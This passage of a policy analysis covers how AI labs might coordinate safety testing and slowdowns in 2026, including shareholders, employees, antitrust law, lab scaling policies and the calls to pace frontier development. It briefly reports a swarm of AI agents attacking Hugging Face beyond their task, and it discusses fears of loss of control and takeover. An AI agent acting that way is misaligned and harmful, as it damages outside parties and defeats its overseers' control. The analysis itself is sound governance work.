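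The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", but a promise to complete a named test before each release is easier to prove false. Shareholders who sue for fraud usually have to show that they lost money when the truth emerged. If a lab secretly abandoned an expensive pledge and its shares rose when investors found out, shareholders would struggle to claim damages, though the Securities and Exchange Commission could still act.

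### Shareholder votes and investors who own several labs

Shareholders at several listed developers have voted on AI proposals, usually about misinformation or oversight rather than a shared limit on frontier development. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation received about 21 per cent of the votes. Similar proposals received about 17 per cent at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet in 2024. At Amazon that year, about 10 per cent of votes supported a new board committee on AI. None of these proposals passed, and most proposals of this kind are only advisory.

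The result at Meta was low, at 17 per cent, partly because Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes. That 17 per cent is more than two-fifths of the votes cast by everyone else. Directors may still take such a result as a sign that outside investors are worried. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company.

Investors may support safety commitments more than the pressure for growth suggests, because many own shares in several rival labs. Suppose a delay costs Lab A's shareholders $10 billion, but customers switch to Lab B and raise its value by $8 billion. An investor who owns 1 per cent of Lab A alone loses $100 million, while one who owns 1 per cent of both labs loses only $20 million. If the delay also makes a serious accident less likely, the second investor may gain overall, since an accident could damage both labs and many other companies in the portfolio.

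Index funds, which buy shares in proportion to a market index, come closest to this description. The research firm Intropic estimates, according to The Korea Times, that they could buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. They already own large stakes in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A common safety standard should appeal to them more than to a venture fund whose returns depend on one lab beating its rivals.

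But these funds also own Nvidia, Broadcom and other companies that sell equipment to the labs. A shared slowdown that reduced spending on chips could hurt all these holdings, so an index fund might prefer common testing rules to common limits on development. Fund managers have been reluctant to use their votes. Vanguard, one of the largest, supported none of the environmental and social proposals at American companies in its 2024 voting season. Diversified ownership gives investors a reason to favour common rules, but there is little sign so far that the largest funds have pressed labs to adopt them.

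### Employees who leave or speak out

Researchers and engineers have leverage because rivals want to hire them and their replacements would need time to learn the lab's systems. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in 2023 to bring back a dismissed chief executive, which shows that employees can defend management as well as challenge it. Many employees worry about the risks of AI, which gives them a reason to support a safety commitment, but they also own shares whose value may depend on releasing the next model quickly.

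A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to leave, because they can sell more of the shares they have already earned. Employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares when they resign. Anthropic's terms allowed certain employees and insiders to sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more after earnings announcements. Someone who leaves in protest still gives up any shares they have not yet earned.

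In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the companies endorsed it. The endorsement made it safer for staff to support the letter publicly. But the letter is a poor test of employees' leverage, because their employers did not oppose it. Endorsing a letter is much easier for a company than delaying a model, and Amodei did not announce Anthropic's six-week delay until the end of November.

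Individual employees were more confrontational. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Amodei called for slower development four days after the resignation, but he may have already planned to, so the timing does not show that Coxon persuaded him. Dagens PS also reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspects some of the warnings were marketing before the labs' stock market listings.

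Employees can influence a decision only if they are free to say what they know. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading labs asked companies to let staff raise safety concerns with boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. California's frontier AI statute now protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

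## Does competition law stop labs from agreeing with one another?

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause in training and a much smaller one to joint safety testing. Labs can warn each other about security flaws or use the same tests without special permission, as long as they don't discuss their commercial plans. In the autumn of 2026, several lab leaders nevertheless asked for an antitrust exemption, and current and former officials doubted that they needed one. The two sides disagreed partly because they had different kinds of agreement in mind.

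### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only when two or more parties agree, so a lab that delays a model on its own does not violate it. A voluntary pledge can count as an agreement even if it is not a contract, and so can an understanding that executives reach in conversation.

American courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, which lawyers call per se illegality. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and cutting output usually fall into this category, and good motives are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making products easier to compare, but they lose if a milder restriction would have worked just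 as well.

Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole sum, including damages for harm its rivals caused. A small lab that joined an unlawful pact could face a bill based on every participant's sales. This gives lawyers for small labs a reason to be cautious even about a pledge that would probably survive in court.

Making a safety commitment conditional on a competitor's can increase antitrust risk. If Anthropic had offered to delay its model on the condition that OpenAI did the same, and OpenAI had accepted, the condition might have reassured investors who feared that Anthropic would lose customers, but it would also have helped a plaintiff prove the agreement that section 1 requires.

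Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production, technical development and investment. An agreement between labs to pause training could involve all three. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 101 also exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the parties must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies normally decide for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and must prove that it does if challenged.

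### Four agreements, from low risk to high

Courts have little experience with safety agreements between AI labs, so these ratings are judgements based on older cases.

| Agreement | Probable treatment in the US | Main difficulty under Article 101 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability data | Rule of reason, with little reason for the agencies to object | Data that reveal commercial plans | Low |
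| Common test standard | Rule of reason | Shutting out rivals, or agreeing not to exceed the standard | Low to moderate |
| Common release threshold | Probably rule of reason, unless it disguises a deal on launch dates | Showing that a joint threshold is indispensable | Moderate to high |
| Joint training pause | Possibly condemned outright as a limit on output | It directly restricts technical development | High |

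The American agencies have already approved something similar to sharing vulnerability data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement saying that companies could share information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if the sharing was properly designed. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. By the same reasoning, a lab could tell its rivals about a prompt that makes models reveal instructions for a weapon. It would take a greater risk if it also told them that fixing the flaw would delay its next release until March.

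A common test has the advantage of helping customers compare products, but established companies may write it to suit themselves. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a society that published a safety code for boilers. An executive of a leading manufacturer sat on one of the society's committees and helped to arrange an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of a rival's device. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

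*The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that the same danger exists in AI, because a lab that helps set a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model passes it. Opening the process to smaller developers and letting an independent body run the tests would reduce this risk.

Companies can also misuse a standard by agreeing not to exceed it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the programme was illegal. The European carmakers who agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required broke Article 101, but the European Commission accepted other parts of their technical cooperation, such as a standard opening for refilling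 the cleaning fluid.

In both cases the authorities were trying to protect the public from companies that jointly held back a safer technology. Labs that want to slow down capabilities and speed up safety work can fairly reply that their aim is the opposite. They would still need to show that their agreement did not also let them spend less on safety.

European law has been more receptive to agreements that keep inferior products off the market. Manufacturers with more than 90 per cent of European washing machine sales agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. In 1999 the European Commission found that this agreement restricted competition but exempted it, partly because it estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Similar reasoning could support a common release threshold for AI models, although the benefit of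 avoiding an unprecedented accident is much harder to calculate than a saving on electricity.

American courts are less willing to weigh public safety against competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because defendants cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Congress can change the law if it thinks competition is dangerous in a particular industry.

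This precedent is awkward for the labs because the usual argument for a joint pause is very similar. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the fear that competition will lead labs to sacrifice safety for the next product. Even if the fear is justified, it is an argument that competition is harmful. A lab would do better in court to argue that a shared threshold gives customers enough confidence to buy AI products at all, because that is a benefit to competition.

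The engineers' rule was also unusually broad, applying to simple projects as well as dangerous ones, so courts might be more likely to accept a narrow rule about one severe risk. Lower courts have occasionally been more flexible. In 1993 an appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement among elite universities to award financial aid based on need.

A joint training pause is the hardest of the four to defend. Holland & Knight warn that opponents can describe it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The labs could reply that courts should condemn outright only the kinds of agreement that experience has shown to be harmful. Even if courts accepted this, the labs would still have to show a benefit to competition under the rule of reason, and a pause by most of the leading developers would remove a great deal of competition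 while it lasted.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, in a submission that Felstead quotes. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Amodei made a stronger request in his essay of 12 September 2026, for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

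PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrower purpose, which was to develop safety standards and coordinate safety measures. The difference matters because an exemption for standards would mostly confirm what the law already allows, while an exemption for joint limits on pace would permit something the law may well forbid.

The developers' complaint about uncertainty was reasonable. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

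The old guidelines, however, would have given the leading labs only limited reassurance. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that they offered a safety zone to collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Several of the leading labs acting together would probably exceed that share.

Ferguson wanted clearer guidance, but not an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington on 15 September. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both. He was concerned that regulation would make entering the market expensive for new companies, while the exemption would let existing ones coordinate. David Sacks later raised a related objection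 to Amodei's proposed federal statute, calling the proposal regulatory capture.

Two former Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, the former head of the FTC, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so no exemption was needed. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

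Kanter's argument is convincing for shared tests and warnings about vulnerabilities, but it does not help a lab that believes a joint pause is necessary. Khan's argument is also limited because laws on defective products mostly punish a company after someone is hurt and do not help rivals coordinate beforehand. Ferguson's objection is strongest against a broad, permanent exemption. It is weaker against a short pause that the labs must disclose to the agencies in advance, though even a short pause could help the leading labs if smaller rivals had to join it.

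Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, who heads the antitrust division, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement to cover AI. Two days earlier, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

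Woodward spoke five days after Amodei's essay, so the labs' failure to request a meeting by then is only weak evidence of bad faith. But Anthropic had been asking for clarity for two years, long enough to submit a specific plan to the department. Koenig reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October.

The agencies do not appear to have produced new guidance since. The comment period closed in May, but by July they had issued no replacement for the 2000 guidelines, according to aicentral. The experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still debating the need for guidance in mid-November, which suggests the agencies had not yet settled the question.

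### The attempt to use the defence bill

Members of Congress had started work on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, drafted one in June as an amendment to the House version of the annual defence policy bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would have allowed companies to exchange information and assistance to reduce severe AI risks, including weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It also covered coordinated delays in training or release, provided the companies first gave written notice to the attorney general and the FTC.

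The companies would have had to notify the government but not wait for its approval. If sued, they would have had to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a safety purpose. The text expressly ruled out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts in exchanges of safety information.

Latta's amendment would have given labs less certainty than it appears to. The immunity would not have applied if either agency found that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A lab could therefore have given proper notice, started a pause and then lost its protection. The wording also exempted the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, so a plaintiff might have argued that the delay itself was still illegal. But the requirement to describe the proposed restriction suggests that Latta meant to protect both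 the exchange and the delay.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. They apparently included Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. Congress passes a defence policy bill nearly every year, so sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them to it.

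MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats prevented debate on their chamber's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 14 July, objecting to the war in Iran and the bill's total cost. The House narrowly passed its own version eight days later, and its leaders planned to attach a disputed voter identification law before sending it to the Senate, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. MeriTalk's summary of the House bill's technology provisions mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, but no antitrust exemption.

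In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare the House bill only with a Senate committee's text. On 1 December, lawmakers were circulating possible additions on chip exports to the final bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The exemption had therefore not become law through this bill by the start of December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will expire and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

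### Routes to clearance

A business review letter is the simplest option for a specific plan, though the Justice Department can still act later if the plan turns out to harm competition. According to Mondaq, courts may also find official guidance persuasive in private lawsuits. The antitrust agencies can respond quickly when they want to. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 health and safety cooperation within seven days, and they could make a similar promise to AI labs.

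The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that set up a joint research venture. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies have notified the antitrust agencies, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. A shared testing laboratory could qualify, but an agreement to pause development probably could not, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the research companies do outside the venture.

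A statutory exemption would protect the labs more firmly than agency guidance, but it would require an act of Congress. It could be much narrower than Latta's, for example covering only the exchange of test results, and could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

Labs could also make agreements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials monitor the companies' meetings. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies.

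Section 708 is already law and might suit an emergency in which several labs had to stop using the same dangerous technique. But it would give the president and the attorney general a veto over the agreement, and President Trump opposes a coordinated slowdown.

A government mandate avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement. They can also lobby for that law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court protected railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws against their trucking competitors. Labs may therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause that they could not safely arrange among themselves.

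Informal encouragement from officials is not enough to protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not protect them, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. The signatories of the White House accord, who plan regular meetings on standards, should not assume that the president's support gives them immunity.

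### How much does the law obstruct in practice?

Labs have repeatedly cooperated on safety without an antitrust exemption. Felstead cites an information-sharing arrangement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models that year. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their technology. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the antitrust division, said his staff monitored cooperation in AI, but he declined to comment on that project.

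These examples make it hard to accept antitrust law as a reason for refusing outside audits, withholding warnings about vulnerabilities or declining to use a common test. As Felstead notes, even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter a company. But a lab with that fear can ask for a business review letter, describe the plan narrowly and keep release dates out of the discussion. If it has done none of these, the law is probably not its main reason for refusing.

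Competition law becomes an obstacle when labs want to rely on each other's restraint. Labs could all let the same independent evaluator test their models against a published threshold, and each could decide separately what to do if its model failed. This would carry little antitrust risk, but a lab that held back its model would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same. A binding agreement would provide that assurance, but a court might strike it down.

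## Why is it harder to agree to slow down than to agree to test?

Testing a model takes money, staff time and computing power. Delaying one also gives rivals time to catch up, and a lab can't make up for that by spending more on safety. Developers have therefore promised tests fairly readily but attached conditions to promises of delay. In the autumn of 2026, some of them began to ask for rules that would slow all developers at once.

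### What a delay costs when rivals keep going

Suppose Lab A is twelve weeks ahead of Lab B. If Lab A delays its next model by six weeks and Lab B carries on, Lab A loses half its lead. If both delay by six weeks, the lead is still twelve weeks.

A delay also has a benefit, because it gives both labs' safety teams more time. Say that a week of lead is worth one point to each lab, and that each six-week delay is worth four points to both of them, since a serious accident at either would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry. Lab A's results, compared with neither lab delaying, are then:

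| | Lab B carries on | Lab B delays |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A carries on | 0 | +10 |
| Lab A delays | −2 | +8 |

Labs A and B each score higher by carrying on, whether or not the other delays. Both therefore carry on and score zero, although each would score eight if they both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Testing doesn't create the same problem. If a lab gains the same four points of safety from a set of tests and loses one point by running them, it gains three points overall even if the other lab doesn't test.

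The result depends on these invented numbers. If a delay were worth seven points of safety to the lab itself, Lab A would benefit from delaying even if it did so alone. The two kinds of promise also overlap, because a lab that has promised to act on its test results may have to delay a model that fails.

An agreement to delay is safer for Lab A if it can find out quickly whether Lab B is complying. If Lab B cheats and Lab A finds out after two weeks, Lab A can resume work after losing two weeks of its lead instead of six.

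### Escape clauses in company policies

OpenAI has written this concern about rivals into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out how it tracks dangerous capabilities and guards against them. OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line when the company published the framework that April.

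Before adjusting its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions should prevent a sudden collapse in standards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If several labs had the same clause, each could relax its safeguards in response to another and still claim to be slightly stricter than the lab it was following.

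Anthropic's original promise, in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, was firmer. The company said it would pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in 2024. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and push the US government to regulate.

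Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if the risk of catastrophe was significant, but only while it had a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

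The reasoning for requiring a lab to pause only while it has a significant lead is plausible, but the rule has odd results. If Lab A is twelve weeks ahead and considers eight weeks a significant lead, it would have to pause alone for only four weeks before the condition lapsed. Two labs that are level would never have to pause, although each is most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

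Both companies' clauses let a lab do less if its rivals are careless, but don't oblige it to do more if its rivals show restraint. A conditional commitment to delay would fill that gap, because Lab A would promise in advance to stop if Lab B did.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one lab's discovery of a dangerous capability would stop the others as well. It has five steps:

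1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

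The third step changes how much a lab loses by taking the second. If Lab A's model fails and Lab A stops alone for six weeks, it loses half its lead, so it has a reason to test less strictly or interpret a doubtful result generously. If Lab B stops too, Lab A can report the failure without losing its lead. However, Lab B then has to stop because of a problem in another lab's model, so it may dispute the result or claim that its own work is not "related".

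Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement with one another. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who oversees the tests and the pauses. In the fourth, the law requires them to take part. With a shared auditor, rivals would have less need to discuss their models with each other, though a joint pause could still break competition law. Only the legal version would bind a developer that refused to join.

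### The calls for pacing in 2026

Amodei asked for compulsory testing before he asked for slower development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he wanted the law to require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He thought more aggressive rules might be necessary later. That month, his co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague also suggested temporarily slowing frontier AI development.

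By 12 September, Amodei had decided that testing and other safety work needed more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though this was not part of their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

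He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that current models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two required others to agree.

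The endorsements came quickly but committed the endorsers to little. Elon Musk wrote within about an hour that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and that evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of them said how long a delay would last or at what level of capability they would stop.

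Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg rejected the calls for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that competition and legal liability already give each lab enough reason to train its models safely, because customers would reject agents that did not follow their instructions and a lab that caused harm would have to pay for it (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking any other lab to do the same.

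In terms of the example, Zuckerberg thinks a delay can be worth seven points to the lab that delays. He may be right about defects that customers notice before buying. He is less convincing about a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what a company can pay, and most of the victims might never have been its customers.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

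- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
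- **Pacing:** the government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The first three principles mainly require a lab to spend money and give up some secrecy. The last two could make it lose its lead, so it has the most reason to want those two applied to its rivals.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter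 a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between labs and gives governments no specific role, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants public agencies to have the power to stop a model.

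Unlike an equal delay, a common threshold at which labs must prove their safeguards can also change one lab's lead over another. Suppose Lab A is twelve weeks ahead of Lab B. If Lab A reaches the threshold and spends six weeks proving its safeguards, its lead falls to six weeks. The lead returns to twelve weeks if Lab B later needs the same time. But if Lab A has published its methods and Lab B can copy them at once, the lead stays at six weeks. Lab A's safety work would then have helped its rival catch up, so a lab near the front might prefer a fixed waiting period for everyone.

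### What the labs did alone

| Company | What it did without waiting for rivals | What it wants to apply to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted embedded evaluators; delayed pre-training by at least six weeks; adopted a 14-day wait | A legal duty to admit evaluators; a 60 to 90 day wait; capability thresholds with government power to block models |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; promised embedded evaluators; chose to publish a measure of its progress | Limits on capability relative to people; shared safeguards at each threshold |
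| Meta | Delayed Muse by several months; used independent evaluators in several areas | No joint slowdown |

Anthropic delayed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January and may extend the delay if its safety work falls short, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Business Times reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

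By another measure, the delay was very small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long each measure would postpone dangerous capabilities. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
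| A 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60 to 90 day wait after every advance | About 2 months and about 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay matters when competing companies are a few months apart. But Anthropic continued its research, so it could keep improving its methods while the training run was on hold. This probably also reduced how much the delay hurt its competitive position. A lab can therefore announce a long delay to one stage of development without giving up much, so comparisons of such announcements should account for the work that continued.

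A waiting period is harder to accept than testing because it restricts something more valuable, researchers' use of their lab's newest model. The Straits Times reported that METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a lab produced four frontier models a year, a 14-day wait for each would keep its researchers from using the newest one for 56 days a year. A 90-day wait would do so for 360 days, leaving them almost always one model behind. Anthropic could lose a great deal if it accepted a 90-day wait and OpenAI did not.

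OpenAI's September pause was broader than a delay to one training run, and the company said it came at a "real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. They did not say how far the pause had set the company back, so it is hard to compare OpenAI's sacrifice with Anthropic's.

### Are the labs already free to slow down?

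On the day of Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, according to Berkowitz. He said that otherwise their appeal would look like a bid for regulatory capture. Some people who are far more afraid of AI than Sacks is also think the labs should act alone. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, waiting 14 days after each would delay it by only 84 days.

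The labs are free to slow down, and two of them did in the autumn. After Anthropic's June appeal, the AI researcher Gary Marcus had charged that the labs' words required no sacrifice from them, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The autumn slowdowns weaken that charge, but Häggström is right that Anthropic's own wait was far shorter than the one it recommends for everybody. The gap makes sense if Amodei fears losing his lead, though it also means Anthropic has not yet shown it would accept the full burden of its own proposal.

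Acting alone would be a better strategy if others followed. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. This could help spread embedded evaluators, since a rival that copies the practice becomes more attractive to recruits. It is less likely to spread delays, because a rival can gain more by using another company's delay to catch up. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, as Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi.

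### Regulatory capture and the race with China

The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, because an equal delay keeps developers in their current order. Lab B would stay twelve weeks behind Lab A for as long as the delay lasted, and might reasonably suspect Lab A's motives. But a wait that applies only to significantly more capable models restricts the leaders first, and a developer well below the frontier could keep using every model it had. To protect competition, Congress could write the speed limit that way instead of imposing a general freeze.

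China poses a harder problem because it limits how long American labs can slow down together. Amodei acknowledged in September that if they slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would move ahead. Suppose the best Chinese lab is 26 weeks behind Lab A and 14 weeks behind Lab B. A joint American delay of 20 weeks would leave Lab A ahead of the Chinese lab but put Lab B behind it. The American lab with the smallest lead would therefore be the first to want the delay to end.

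President Trump thinks even the debate helps China, according to Thomas. Amodei proposes preserving the American lead by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection of models against theft and copying. These measures could allow a delay of weeks or months. Lifland thinks the work needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause American AI research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

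*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, a Shanghai laboratory and its partner published a framework with "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on a model's further development, but it is only an example that developers can choose to adopt. Chinese labs may therefore be open to common tests, but these pledges are little evidence of whether they would slow down while racing against competitors.

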